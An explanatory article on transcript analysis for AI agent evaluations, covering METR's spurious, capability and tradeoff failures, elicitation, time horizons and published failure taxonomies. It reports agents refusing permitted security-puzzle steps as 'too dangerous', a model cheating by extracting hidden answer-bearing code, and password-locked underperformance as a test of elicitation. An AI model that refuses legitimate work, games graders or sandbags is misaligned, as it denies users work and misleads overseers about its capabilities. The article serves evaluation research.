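# Classifying why AI agents fail long tasks by reviewing their transcripts

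## What does a transcript record, and why does a failed run need explaining?

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools, such as a command line or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. Government institutes, AI companies and independent organisations test agents by giving them tasks and counting how many they complete. The count doesn't show why an agent failed. The model may lack a skill the task needs, a tool may have broken, or the grading software may have rejected a correct answer. To find out which, evaluators read the record of the attempt. They call this transcript analysis or log analysis. The practice is new, and Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) observed in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* that much of the know-how is still in blog posts and internal reports.

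### The loop and the software around it

A language model only produces text, so developers make it act by putting it inside a scaffold of prompts, tools and a control loop. The scaffold sends the model the task instructions and a description of the tools. The model replies with text, which often includes reasoning, and a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format to run a command or edit a file. The scaffold executes the request, adds the result to the conversation, including any error messages, and sends everything back to the model. A task can take anywhere from a few of these rounds to thousands. The conversation is the model's only memory of the run. Once it exceeds what the model can process at one time, the scaffold has to cut or summarise the older parts, which can remove useful details.

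The harness is the software around the scaffold. It hosts the agent in an isolated computing environment, enforces limits, records events and grades the result. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) make roughly this distinction in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*. They add that it is less clear in practice, because some benchmarks ship with their own scaffold and some model providers build tool calling into their interfaces.

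In a typical set-up, Dubois and colleagues gave agents the 40 tasks of Cybench, a set of security puzzles in which the agent must find a hidden string of text called a flag. The scaffold used ReAct, a common loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting, and provided two tools, one for shell commands and one for Python code. Each agent attempted each task ten times, and each attempt is called a run. A run could use up to 2.5 million tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). The grader passed a run if the agent gave the correct flag and failed it otherwise.

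A run ends when the agent submits a final answer, when it reaches a limit on steps, time, tokens or cost, or when something crashes. The grader then compares the answer with a reference, runs tests on the agent's code, or uses another language model to judge the result. Graders can also make mistakes, so Kirgis and colleagues want the log to include the grader's input, rubric and decision.

A transcript normally records the instructions, the model's messages, the tool calls and the tool outputs. Depending on the model and the set-up, it may also include the model's reasoning, timestamps, token counts, error codes and the score. It is not always complete. The benchmark, the scaffold and a system prompt added by the model's provider may each supply part of what the model saw, and a reviewer who has only one of these parts can misjudge what the agent was supposed to do.

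### One failed run

In an invented example, a program adds up hourly readings from electricity meters, and its totals for October and March are wrong. The agent has to find the fault, fix it and write the corrected totals to a file. A skilled programmer would need about four hours. The harness allows two million tokens, and the grader compares the agent's file with a reference file.

The run takes three hours and 176 steps, and it scores zero. The agent starts well, reading the code and reproducing the wrong totals within thirty steps. At step 41 it tries to install a package for unpacking the meter files. According to the instructions, a package server is available, but nobody has started it, so the tool returns a connection error. The agent writes its own unpacking code instead, which takes sixty steps and half a million tokens. At step 118 it discovers that the program counts one hour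 twice on the October night when the clocks go back, and fixes the error.

The March total still differs slightly from a control figure in the documentation. At step 160 the model's reasoning attributes the gap to bad source data, and the agent moves on with 600,000 tokens unused. The gap actually comes from the program, which fills in a reading for an hour that never existed, the reverse of its October mistake. At step 170 the agent starts a full check of its work. The check exceeds the five-minute limit on tool calls, the tool returns an empty output with no error message, and the model's next message treats the check as passed. The agent submits totals with two decimal places. The instructions don't specify the number of decimal places, but the reference file has three and the grader accepts only an exact match.

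The transcript doesn't give a single clear reason for the zero, but it does cast doubt on the conclusion someone might draw from the score alone, that the model cannot debug code that handles dates. The grader's rule and the March error were each enough to fail the run, so fixing only one would have left the score at zero. The agent used a lot of tokens because of the missing server, but it never ran out, so that problem probably wasn't decisive. A proper time-out message might have led the agent to repeat the check in smaller pieces and look at March again, or it might have changed nothing. The model may have missed the March error because it lacked the ability to find it or because it stopped looking too soon. It had found the October twin about forty steps earlier, which suggests that it stopped too soon, but the transcript can't confirm this because it doesn't show what would have happened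 if the agent had kept going.

Very different transcripts could end in the same score of zero. The model could have refused the task in its first message, or the harness could have crashed at step 90. Dubois and colleagues got unexpectedly low scores on their security puzzles, and when they read some of the low-scoring runs, they found agents that had declined key steps, often as "too dangerous", or had stopped halfway. The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* points out that pass rates measure how often agents fail but not why.

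### From "it failed" to "it can't"

Whether the reason for a failure matters depends on what the evaluator wants to know. A company that plans to use this exact agent, with these tools and this budget, can fairly count a failure against the agent whatever the cause, since its customers would run into the same defects. Kirgis and colleagues make a similar point about token limits. A tight limit that stops the agent early distorts a test of a model's general capacity for cyberattacks, but if the test is meant to measure one specific combination of model, scaffold and budget, the limit is part of what it measures.

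Tests for dangerous capabilities are meant to show whether a model could, for example, carry out a cyberattack or automate AI research, and a low score counts as evidence that it could not. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published observations in November that it had made in September. It judged it unlikely, with stated uncertainty, that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. Any judgement that relies on failed tasks makes three assumptions. The first is that the tasks are no harder than the harmful activity, or are at least a necessary part of it. The second is that the agent failed because the model lacked the ability to succeed. The third is that nobody else with access to the model could do much better with reasonable effort.

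One genuine success shows that a model can do a task, but we have to rule out other explanations for a failure before concluding that it can't. A trivial bug lowers a model's score on an ordinary benchmark. In a safety test, the same bug makes the model seem safer than it is, and people may then release it with weaker safeguards than it needs.

This is why evaluators work on elicitation, which means getting a model to show what it can do through better prompts, tools, scaffolding or further training. Under-elicitation means that a test measures less capability than the model would show with reasonable further effort. In guidelines for evaluators, METR (2024) set the target as the capability that people could plausibly reach by improving a model after its initial training. It gave several reasons for not testing the model exactly as it comes. Thieves, or staff with access, could modify it.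 Many users will try many clever prompts. An outside evaluator may also worry that the developer has adjusted the model to fail the specific tasks in the test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

Some of the causes of failure in those guidelines are small, such as agent code that cuts off the end of the task instructions or a wrong token limit that stops the run early. METR calls such failures spurious, in contrast to failures with no obvious fix, and the safety inference depends on telling the two apart. Outsiders can't always check this themselves. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and expected low risk if trends held, it relied partly on OpenAI's own assertions about elicitation.

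The token limit can cause failures even when nothing is broken. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the AI Security Institute found that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. In a much longer test from the same report, a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 9.8 steps with 10 million tokens. Across this test and a shorter one on an industrial control system, the institute found that going from 10 million to 100 million tokens brought gains of up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. The operator needed more money to use the larger budget, but no technical skill. A low score at 10 million tokens is therefore weak evidence about what a well-funded attacker could get out of the same model.

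### The time horizon

Many evaluators now summarise an agent's ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task at which the agent succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled human needs, not the time the agent takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the horizon is calculated. METR first estimates the human time for each task, usually from the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. It then runs the agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. The curve gives the probability of success at human time t as 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b log t)), where a and b are the fitted parameters. It crosses 50% at the horizon, t = e^(a/b).

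A failed run lowers the estimated chance of success on tasks of about that length, whatever caused the failure, so a batch of broken long tasks shortens the estimated horizon just as a real lack of skill would. The AI Security Institute warns that evaluations with too small a token budget also underestimate the true horizon. The curve is also only an approximation. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed 228 tasks and 26 AI models and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI, so raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is a much smaller achievement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

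### Why long runs are harder to explain

The time-horizon measure goes back to METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which noted that agents often seemed to struggle more with stringing many actions together than with any single step. METR came to regard horizons above 16 hours as unreliable on the task suite it used for most of 2026. In November it published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new suite includes more open-ended tasks and ones that would take humans far longer.

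More things can go wrong in a longer run. Suppose each step has a one-in-a-thousand chance of a breakdown that ends the run and has nothing to do with the model's ability. The chance of at least one such breakdown in n steps is 1 − 0.999^n, which is about 2% for 20 steps and 39% for 500. This is only an illustration, because real agents recover from many breakdowns. The model's own mistakes also accumulate in this way, so an evaluator can't use the arithmetic to predict which kind of failure will dominate. Kirgis and colleagues accept that better-built tests could in theory prevent breakdowns unrelated to the model's ability, but doubt that even careful designers can foresee everything an agent will do in a long task.

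Long runs are also expensive, so evaluators do fewer of them. With six runs per task, a single crash that counts as a failure moves the success rate on that task by 17 percentage points. Discarding doubtful runs can also make results less reliable, as METR (2026) found when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In many runs the model had cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimated time horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted these runs as failures and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data on several of the most informative long tasks and gave an estimate of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of these figures robust. It still concluded that the model was below OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement, based on other benchmark scores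 that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend.

Transcripts are also hard to review because they are so long. In an early study of 6,390 runs on security tasks, the AI Security Institute found that many transcripts were as long as a novel. More recent ones can be far longer. *Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, 2026) examines a single run in which an agent had to produce a machine learning paper. The main agent made 554 tool calls and launched 79 sub-agents to take on parts of the work. Together they generated almost 13 million tokens, 89% of them from the sub-agents. The software running the agent compressed the earlier conversation eight times to make room. To explain a flaw in the final paper, a reviewer may have to trace it back to an instruction dropped in one of these compressions, or to a sub-agent's mistake hundreds of steps earlier. Few people have both the expertise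 and the time to do this. Even a reviewer who finds the source may not be able to tell whether the model or the set-up was at fault. Pilditch and colleagues built software to help reviewers investigate that question, but they caution that separating the two requires evidence from outside the transcript.

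## What makes a failure spurious rather than a limit of capability?

Evaluators need a rule for separating a model's faults from those of its set-up. METR proposed one in its March 2024 elicitation guidelines. In a companion protocol, METR aimed for an evaluation that a small team could finish in about a month, which is too short to try every possible improvement to a model. The team therefore does some basic elicitation, then sorts the remaining failures by how easily further work would remove them.

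### METR's three kinds of failure

A spurious failure is easy to fix and doesn't reflect a limit on what the model can do. For example, a model may refuse a task on ethical grounds, but a little further training would probably stop it refusing.

A capability failure, which METR calls "real", has no obvious fix, and it is unclear whether the model could easily learn what it lacks. METR's examples include reasoning incorrectly about a tricky technical concept and struggling to use information from earlier in the run. The word "real" is a little misleading, because METR also includes failures that could be prevented only by an elaborate scaffold that would take a lot of work to design. A failure in this category therefore doesn't prove that the model can't do the task.

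A tradeoff failure has an easy fix for the task at hand, but the same fix may hurt performance on other tasks. For example, if an agent relies too heavily on one tool, the evaluator can tell it to use that tool less, but the agent may then neglect the tool on a task that needs it.

According to METR, spurious failures have three properties. First, they are unrelated to the model's underlying capability, although they can change scores a great deal. Second, a little training data, some work on the scaffold or a bug fix removes them. Third, a fix that works on one set of tasks works on nearly all others, which distinguishes spurious failures from tradeoffs. An evaluator can check the last two properties by trying a fix. The first is harder to use, because the evaluator is still trying to find out whether the failure reflects underlying capability.

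### Where spurious failures come from

METR divides spurious failures into bugs and underperformance by the agent. Failures caused by bugs are always spurious. An agent bug is a fault in the scaffold, such as a prompt that gives the model the wrong syntax for its tools. A task bug is a fault in the task or its grading. For example, the grader may mark down an agent that reasonably interpreted ambiguous instructions. Infrastructure bugs affect the systems that host the run. For example, an interactive session may expire while the agent is queueing for access to the model.

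An agent underperforms when nothing has broken but it still does worse than the model could. The cause may be the agent's tools, knowledge or disposition. METR treats underperformance as spurious only if a single fix works everywhere, and otherwise as a tradeoff.

METR's list has no separate examples of tooling failures, but its founder, Beth Barnes, described one in an interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*. When METR tested an early version of GPT-4, the model had great trouble using websites. METR had no time to build a better browser, so a person stood in for it, describing pages and clicking on whatever the model selected.

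A knowledge failure is spurious when the model lacks a few facts that would help on any task, such as today's date or how its tools work. Adding a line to every prompt would fix it. If the missing fact matters only for one task, METR treats this as a capability failure.

Disposition failures are the most varied group. Some resemble refusals. A model with web access may insist that it can't use the internet, or it may do part of the task and suggest that someone else finish it. Other failures happen because the agent misunderstands its situation, such as when it waits for approval that nobody is there to give. An agent may also settle for an easier version of the task even though it has plenty of tokens left, keep repeating an unhelpful action, or ignore simple formatting rules.

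To recognise a spurious disposition failure, METR suggests three marks:

- An attentive person who can follow complex instructions, but has no special knowledge of the subject, can spot and correct it.
- GPT-4 can learn to identify examples of it accurately.
- It occurs repeatedly and mostly in the same direction.

It matters whether a model's misjudgments all go in the same direction, because one instruction can correct a model that always assumes tasks are easier than they are, but no single instruction will help a model that sometimes overestimates and sometimes underestimates how many tokens an approach will use. METR lists the second problem as a capability failure.

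A reviewer can't check for repetition in a single transcript. In the electricity meter example, the agent blamed the remaining gap in the March total on bad source data. This resembles a habit on METR's list, assuming that a task that seems too hard must contain a mistake, but a reviewer can't tell from one run whether the agent has that habit. The mark that mentions GPT-4 is also dated. Today's models can recognise many errors that only a specialist would have caught in 2024, so an error isn't superficial just because a model can learn to spot it.

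When METR published the scheme, it had not used it in a full evaluation or checked experimentally whether the types of failure are natural clusters, and it called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only". METR acknowledged in *Resources*, the collection that includes the guidelines, that misclassifying failures can distort the result in either direction. An evaluator who treats a real limit as spurious will overestimate the model, and one who overlooks an easy fix will underestimate it.

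Some informal evidence suggests that experienced evaluators can tell which failures are fixable. The early GPT-4 often referred to text that wasn't there. METR expected training could fix this, so its staff corrected the model whenever it happened, and by 2024 Barnes thought newer models had mostly stopped doing it. She was less sure about hallucinations that a model can avoid only if it is aware of how much it knows. This is one successful prediction, recalled by someone who helped make it, so we can't infer from it how often such judgements are right.

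The UK AI Security Institute's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* uses a simpler division that separates "quality issues", such as refusals and tool faults, from the distinctive ways models fail.

### A question about what would have happened

METR's definitions effectively mean that a failure is spurious if the run would have succeeded after a change that adds no task-specific skill. Because agents behave differently from run to run, the practical test is whether the change would make success much more likely.

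Philosophers have long analysed human abilities by asking whether someone would succeed if they tried. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) adapts this idea to language models. On their account, a model has a capability if, under some background conditions, it reliably succeeds whenever it "tries". Trying in this sense does not require intentions. For instance, an output counts as an attempt at addition if it changes when the numbers change and stays the same when only the wording of the question changes.

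Harding and Sharadin give the example of a person who can tell genuine Ming vases from forgeries. The person may make mistakes in a badly lit room but still has the ability. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) likewise separates competence (having a capability) from performance (successfully showing it). For an agent, a broken tool is like bad lighting, while a refusal means the model didn't try.

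No single fix would have made the meter run succeed, so an evaluator has to consider whether the agent would succeed with all the general fixes in place. If it usually succeeded with a working server, a proper time-out message and clear instructions about decimals, the original failure was spurious. If it kept missing the March error, the failure would be better classified as one of capability, at least until someone found another general fix.

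*Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that process images as well as text, makes a related comparison between two measures of capability on a task that depends on earlier tasks. Natural capability is the model's probability of success without help. Intrinsic capability is its probability of success when the researchers supply correct answers to the earlier tasks, written P(X = 1 | do(A = 1)), where X = 1 means success and do(A = 1) means supplying those answers. If intrinsic capability is much higher, the model fails mainly because of the earlier tasks. An evaluator could use the same method on the meter agent by giving it the correct October fix and counting how often it then found the March error. This could locate the failure, but it couldn't show that the failure was spurious, because the October fix is the kind of task-specific help that the counterfactual excludes.

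Barnes distinguished general from task-specific help by how widely it applies. If a prompt improves performance on a wide range of tasks, it is fair to use, since anyone could include it all the time. A hint written for one task may supply the idea that the task is meant to test. To check whether their fixes are general, evaluators can develop them on one set of tasks and measure performance on another. Ideally, Barnes said, the two sets should differ from each other about as much as the test differs from the real-world activity it represents.

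Fine-tuning, which is further training on a comparatively small set of examples, is harder to judge. It can bring out a skill the model already has or teach it a new one, and the score may improve either way. Harding and Sharadin suggest looking at how much computation the fine-tuning takes. If very little is enough, the model probably had the ability already.

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring how much useful information a model absorbs during training. Just before the model learns from each example, they record its loss, which is the number of bits needed to encode the correct answer given the model's prediction. A confident correct prediction needs few bits and a surprise needs many. The excess description length is then

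EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓ₁ to ℓₙ are the losses on the n training examples and L is the trained model's average loss on new ones.

Suppose a model has a loss of 2 bits on each of its first five training examples and 0.2 bits on each of the next 95, and that its loss on new examples is also 0.2 bits. Its total training loss is 29 bits, and subtracting 100 × 0.2 leaves 9. Another model needs 1,000 examples, over which its loss falls steadily from 2 bits to 0.2. Its total is about 1,100 bits, and subtracting 1,000 × 0.2 leaves about 900. Both models end up equally good at the task, but the first learned so little from its examples that it probably already had the skill and only needed to learn when to use it. Donoway and colleagues give the example of "What is 2 + 2?", which a model could answer with "4", "2 × 2" or "a simple addition problem". One training example may be enough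 to show the model which answer people want.

The measure depends on the training method, so comparisons make sense only if researchers keep the method the same or vary it deliberately. Much of the paper's argument also relies on simplified models of learning, which Donoway and colleagues present as illustrations rather than accurate descriptions of neural networks.

### Three hard cases

METR classifies a failure as a tradeoff if the agent's browser works on most websites but leaves out an important part of one page that the task requires. A programmer could fix this with a few lines of code for that site, without making the model more capable. But the fix wouldn't help on any other site, and an evaluator who wrote one for every failed task would be fitting the agent to the test. When METR was testing GPT-4, it found a more general fault: the browsing tools it tried, which were made for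 blind people, essentially didn't support JavaScript, which a great many websites need. Failures caused by this are much closer to spurious, because adding JavaScript support would help across a wide range of tasks.

In another case, an agent checks each step so carefully that it runs out of tokens before finishing. METR calls this a tradeoff too, because an instruction to check less would help this run but cause mistakes in others. If an agent instead submits an answer without checking it and has plenty of tokens left, METR classifies the failure as spurious, because the scaffold can tell the agent how many tokens remain and remind it to check, which should help on almost any task.

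Telling the agent its remaining budget might also solve the problem of excessive checking. If the agent then paced itself, it had only lacked information, and the failure was spurious. If it still sometimes overestimated and sometimes underestimated its budget, the failure would count as a capability failure under METR's lists. If someone had set the token limit too low by mistake, the cause would be an infrastructure bug. A reviewer therefore can't classify a failure just from the fact that the agent ran out of tokens.

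Finally, a model may drop a promising approach after one error. METR lists this as a tradeoff, alongside the opposite mistake of pursuing a hopeless approach for too long. Dropping an approach is often the right decision, so an instruction never to do so would save some runs and ruin others. The model needs to judge which approaches are worth continuing. By contrast, METR calls it spurious when a model gives up on the whole task with tokens to spare, because if only the score matters, an agent almost never gains by stopping early.

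That judgement may itself be a skill that the model lacks. Barnes suggested testing this by collecting examples of such decisions, such as whether a strategy is promising or whether to start again, and fine-tuning the model on them. If the model couldn't learn to make them correctly, this would be good evidence of a real limit. In 2024 she expected that models would do about as well as people in most cases, given a reasonably large set of examples.

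People make these misjudgements too. Barnes recalled an Anthropic research engineer who scored zero on one of METR's tasks after spending all the time on an ambitious approach that didn't work. The score was poor evidence that the engineer lacked the skill to do the task.

### Why the answer depends on the question

Which changes to the set-up the counterfactual should allow depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Kirgis and colleagues call a tight token limit a problem of internal validity when it distorts a test of general ability. When the limit is part of the configuration under test, the problem is one of external validity, or whether the result will hold in real use, where the budget may differ. They advise evaluators to decide what they are testing before they analyse any transcripts, since that decision also determines how much evidence they need.

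In a safety test, the relevant changes are those a potential attacker could make. Harding and Sharadin point out that an ordinary user of a commercial chatbot can usually change only the prompt, because the developer controls everything else. If the developer adds a filter that blocks every harmful answer, the model can still produce such answers, but the system as a whole can't, so an ordinary user can't get them. Someone who stole the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, could run the model without the filter.

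A thief could also fine-tune the model to remove refusals and bad habits that ordinary users have to put up with. Donoway and colleagues note that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas teaching it a new one takes more information. The same refusal can therefore be a real barrier when assessing a public chatbot but a spurious failure when assessing what would happen if the model leaked.

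Another possible threat is the model itself. Barnes argued that an ability is less worrying if the model can't use it reliably, because a harmful plan would usually require the model to perform well many times in a row. She made an exception for abilities so dangerous that using them once would be enough to cause the harm. Unreliability is less reassuring if the threat is theft, since a thief might be able to train the model to use the ability consistently.

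Even with the attacker specified, evaluators have to decide how much ingenuity to allow for. METR's standard is whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the model's results. Evaluators don't have to rule out that one of a hundred untested ideas might work very well, so they could miss some capability, though perhaps not much. After testing GPT-4, METR forecast how quickly the public would find ways to get more out of it, and Barnes said the actual discoveries were at the low end of the forecast. That was one model several years ago, so it is weak evidence about today's much more capable agents.

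### Is persistence part of capability?

Giving up may seem to be a limit of capability rather than just a disposition, because much of a long task consists of noticing mistakes, trying again and staying with the problem. We wouldn't say that a programmer who always quits after an hour can do a four-hour job, however much she knows. The distinction can be small, since METR lists giving up with tokens left as spurious but getting distracted from the goal or forgetting it as a capability failure.

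Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, offer a way to distinguish capabilities from dispositions, which they call propensities. More of a capability never hurts. They model the chance of success as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the model's ability, b is the difficulty of the task, a controls how sharply the chance changes, and σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. With a propensity, both too little and too much can cause failure. The chance of success is then proportional to

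σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

where θ is now the strength of the propensity and l and u are the lower and upper limits of an ideal band. If there is no upper limit, the second factor becomes 1 and the formula for a capability returns.

They illustrate this with a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A very cautious model takes the certain $10, and a reckless one gambles on the $500. Only a model between these extremes takes the second option.

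Romero-Alvarado and colleagues didn't measure persistence, but it seems to fit the same pattern, since an agent can abandon an approach too soon or stick with it too long. The band also helps explain METR's distinction between spurious and tradeoff failures. If a model is less persistent than almost every task requires, making it more persistent in general will help on nearly all of them. If it is too persistent for some tasks and not persistent enough for others, a general change in either direction will help on some and hurt on others.

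Their experiments give the objection some support. They shifted the propensities of models from six families in either direction and found that propensities estimated on one benchmark predicted behaviour on new tasks. Capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either did alone, so a prediction of how an unmodified agent will perform should take both into account. The evidence is limited, however, because the tests were deliberately easy multiple-choice questions about traits such as risk aversion and a preference for red over blue, which are very different from a task that takes an agent several hours.

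A safety evaluator can accept all this and still not count a lack of persistence as a limit of capability. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) extends this work to more traits and describes moving a model along a scale from −3 to +3 with system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. If a few lines of text can change a disposition, it won't stop an attacker who can write them. Barnes said that giving up on a task, or asking for help when no user is there, is clearly not a real limit of capability, although she conceded that the idea of having a capability is fuzzy.

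METR's guidelines recommend that an evaluation ideally detect a model's full capabilities even if its disposition keeps it from using them. One way to check this is to train a model to perform badly unless it receives a password. A sound evaluation should give this model the same score whether or not it receives the password. METR suggested this test but did not require it.

The reply depends on someone being able to change the disposition. Harding and Sharadin discuss a hypothetical model trained so effectively against hate speech that no prompt can get it to try to produce any. The model might still succeed if it tried, yet it seems wrong to say that it has the ability. One way to avoid this problem is to say that a model has an ability only if some action that would lead to success is practically available to it. The same test can be applied to persistence. If no prompt, scaffold or modest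 amount of training can keep a model working, its tendency to quit limits everyone who uses it, including attackers. But the tendency is spurious for anyone who can overcome it by adding a simple loop that sends the model back to work. Experiments that prevent agents from stopping early can show which case applies to a particular model.

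## Can the published failure taxonomies tell the two kinds apart?

Researchers have published many taxonomies of agent failures, most of them for developers who want to repair an agent. A developer can start from a symptom, such as an agent that repeats itself or stops early, and try repairs until the symptom goes away. An evaluator who wants to know what the model can do has to separate spurious failures from capability failures, which also requires knowing the cause. The same symptom can come from a tool that has stopped responding or from a missing skill.

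### Naming the symptoms

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduces one widely used list, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy (MAST). It is based on systems in which several agents share a task. In some of these systems, the agents play different roles in a software company. Annotators read more than 150 transcripts without fixed categories in mind, noted each problem they saw, and grouped the notes until further transcripts added nothing new. Each annotator spent over 20 hours on this work.

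Three annotators then labelled the same five transcripts and barely agreed. Their Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement. They rewrote, merged and split the definitions over several rounds until their kappa reached 0.88. An automated annotator based on OpenAI's o1 model reached a kappa of 0.77 with the experts. These figures suggest that people can learn to apply the labels consistently, but two reviewers can agree that an agent stopped early and both be wrong about why.

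MAST has 14 failure modes in three groups. Specification issues (42% of recorded failures) include disobeying the task, repeating steps, losing the conversation history and not knowing when to stop. Inter-agent misalignment (37%) includes failing to ask for clarification, withholding information and acting against one's own stated reasoning. Verification failures (21%) include stopping early and checking the result badly or not at all. The systems studied ran on models such as GPT-4o, so the shares may be quite different today.

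The groups don't reliably identify causes, although their names suggest that they do. An agent that ignores clear instructions counts as a specification issue. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applied MAST to agents with a single controller, and 32% of the labels still fell under inter-agent misalignment. Some failure modes also depend on how developers connect the agents. According to *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026), lost conversation history and conversation resets don't arise when each agent keeps its own context, which suggests that the scaffold at least partly causes them. The paper lists step repetition with them, which is harder to accept because agents working alone repeat steps too.

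*IBM and UC Berkeley Diagnose Why Enterprise Agents Fail* (Sebin, Jha and colleagues, 2026) used MAST to label 310 runs of an agent that investigates faults in computer systems. Kimi-K2, one of the three models tested, repeated steps in over 90% of its successful runs. An engineer may have good reason to check the same measurement twice, for instance to see whether a service is recovering. Gemini 3 Flash repeated itself less in failed runs than in successful ones, so it may sometimes have failed because it didn't check often enough.

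Most failed runs also showed several symptoms at once. Gemini 3 Flash, the strongest of the three models, averaged 2.6 failure modes per failed run, Kimi-K2 averaged 4.7 and GPT-OSS-120B averaged 5.3. Sebin and colleagues tried to identify the modes that mattered by comparing failed runs with successful ones. Incorrect verification was 52% more common in Gemini's failures, and they call it a fatal flaw, but in their closing summary they list it among the flaws from which agents can recover. Both may be true in different runs. It is reasonable to suspect a mode that is common among failures, but the comparison can't show that it caused any particular failure.

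They recommend changes outside the model, such as software that detects loops and a check that requires evidence before the agent can stop. If these worked on most tasks, METR would call many of the failures spurious. The best evidence that such changes help comes from the original MAST study. Without changing the model, Cemri and colleagues raised the success rate of a system called ChatDev from 25.0% to 34.4% with better prompts and to 40.6% by reorganising how its agents worked together.

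So at least some of the original failures didn't reflect a fixed limit of the model. But ChatDev still failed more than half its tasks, and Cemri and colleagues concluded that simple fixes were not enough. Under METR's scheme, the failures that better prompts removed would look spurious, provided the same prompts help on other tasks. Failures that only an elaborate redesign can remove would count as capability failures, even if the model never changes.

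### Blaming the model or the system

Research teams disagree about what causes the symptoms. Cemri and colleagues suspect that better models alone won't solve the problem. They compare agent systems to human organisations, which can fail badly when their structure is flawed, even if their members are capable.

In *TRACE*, Roy Chowdhury, Acikgoz and colleagues emphasise the agent's abilities. They analysed about 10,000 runs by seven models on four benchmarks and divided the failures into three groups: mismatches between plans and actions, failures to monitor progress, and failures to evaluate the outcome. They link each type of failure to skills such as self-correction, tracking the current state and following policies. They attribute certain patterns to poor agent capabilities because those patterns recurred across benchmarks and model families.

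Recurrence makes it unlikely that one broken task or grader explains a pattern, but it doesn't distinguish a missing skill from a bad habit, since different models can share either. METR even treats recurring errors in the same direction as a sign of a spurious failure. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues recommend training agents with feedback on individual steps. Measuring how much of this training the models need would help show whether they lack a skill or have a bad habit.

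In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) used a task design that rules out some explanations for failure. For web browsing and operating systems, they started with tasks that GPT-5-mini always solved, then lengthened them by inserting steps or combining several tasks. They also tested agents on databases and simulated robot arms, and collected more than 3,100 runs. As the robot tasks grew longer, the GPT-5 model's success rate fell from 93% to 7%. If a model had already solved the short version of a task, a defect in that version can't explain why it failed the long one. But lengthening a task could introduce new defects, and a long run may overflow the model's context when a short one doesn't.

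To classify the failures, they combined a review of earlier research with failure mode and effects analysis, a method engineers use to list how a product or process might go wrong. They ended up with seven categories, and a run can belong to several:

- Process-level risks, which accounted for 72.5% of the failures, cover the environment, the instructions, planning errors and the accumulation of earlier errors.
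- Design-level risks, which accounted for 27.5%, cover memory limitations, "catastrophic forgetting" and false assumptions.

On 40 failed runs, two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.61, and an automated judge agreed with one human annotator at 0.84.

Separating the design-level failures from the rest doesn't separate the scaffold's faults from the model's. The environment category covers both a website or terminal that malfunctions and an agent that fails to notice a change. In one example run, the terminal starts returning nothing, even when the agent tries to print the word "test". Wang, Bai and colleagues mark the first command that returned nothing as the step where the run failed, although the agent was only listing the files in a folder. The terminal may have failed on its own, or the agent's previous command may have jammed it. METR would call the first an infrastructure bug, while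 the second might be the model's own mistake.

The instruction category has the same problem. It includes failures the task writer is responsible for, such as a request for a list of "churned users" that never defines the term, and failures the agent is responsible for, such as a robot putting a block in the matching bowl when the instruction clearly asks for a mismatching one.

Their treatment of memory is more helpful. In the main examples, a memory limitation means older text has dropped out of the model's context, whereas catastrophic forgetting means the text is still there and the model ignores it. A scaffold that handled old text better might prevent the first. The second resembles METR's example of a capability failure, in which a model struggles to use information from earlier in the run. But the full definition of catastrophic forgetting also mentions limited context windows, so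 a reviewer can't rely on the label and has to check what text the model received.

The taxonomies also put the same symptom in different categories. Premature termination is a verification failure in MAST, but *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) puts it under control flow, together with loops and failures to stop. Wang, Bai and colleagues mention early stopping under both planning errors and false assumptions. A developer can tolerate these differences, but an evaluator who treats the category as the cause will reach a different conclusion with each taxonomy.

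### Tracing an error to its source

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, set out to record what symptom labels omit. They looked for the earliest fault whose consequences reached the final failure, then asked what carried it forward, whether anything in the transcript contradicted it, and which control could have caught it.

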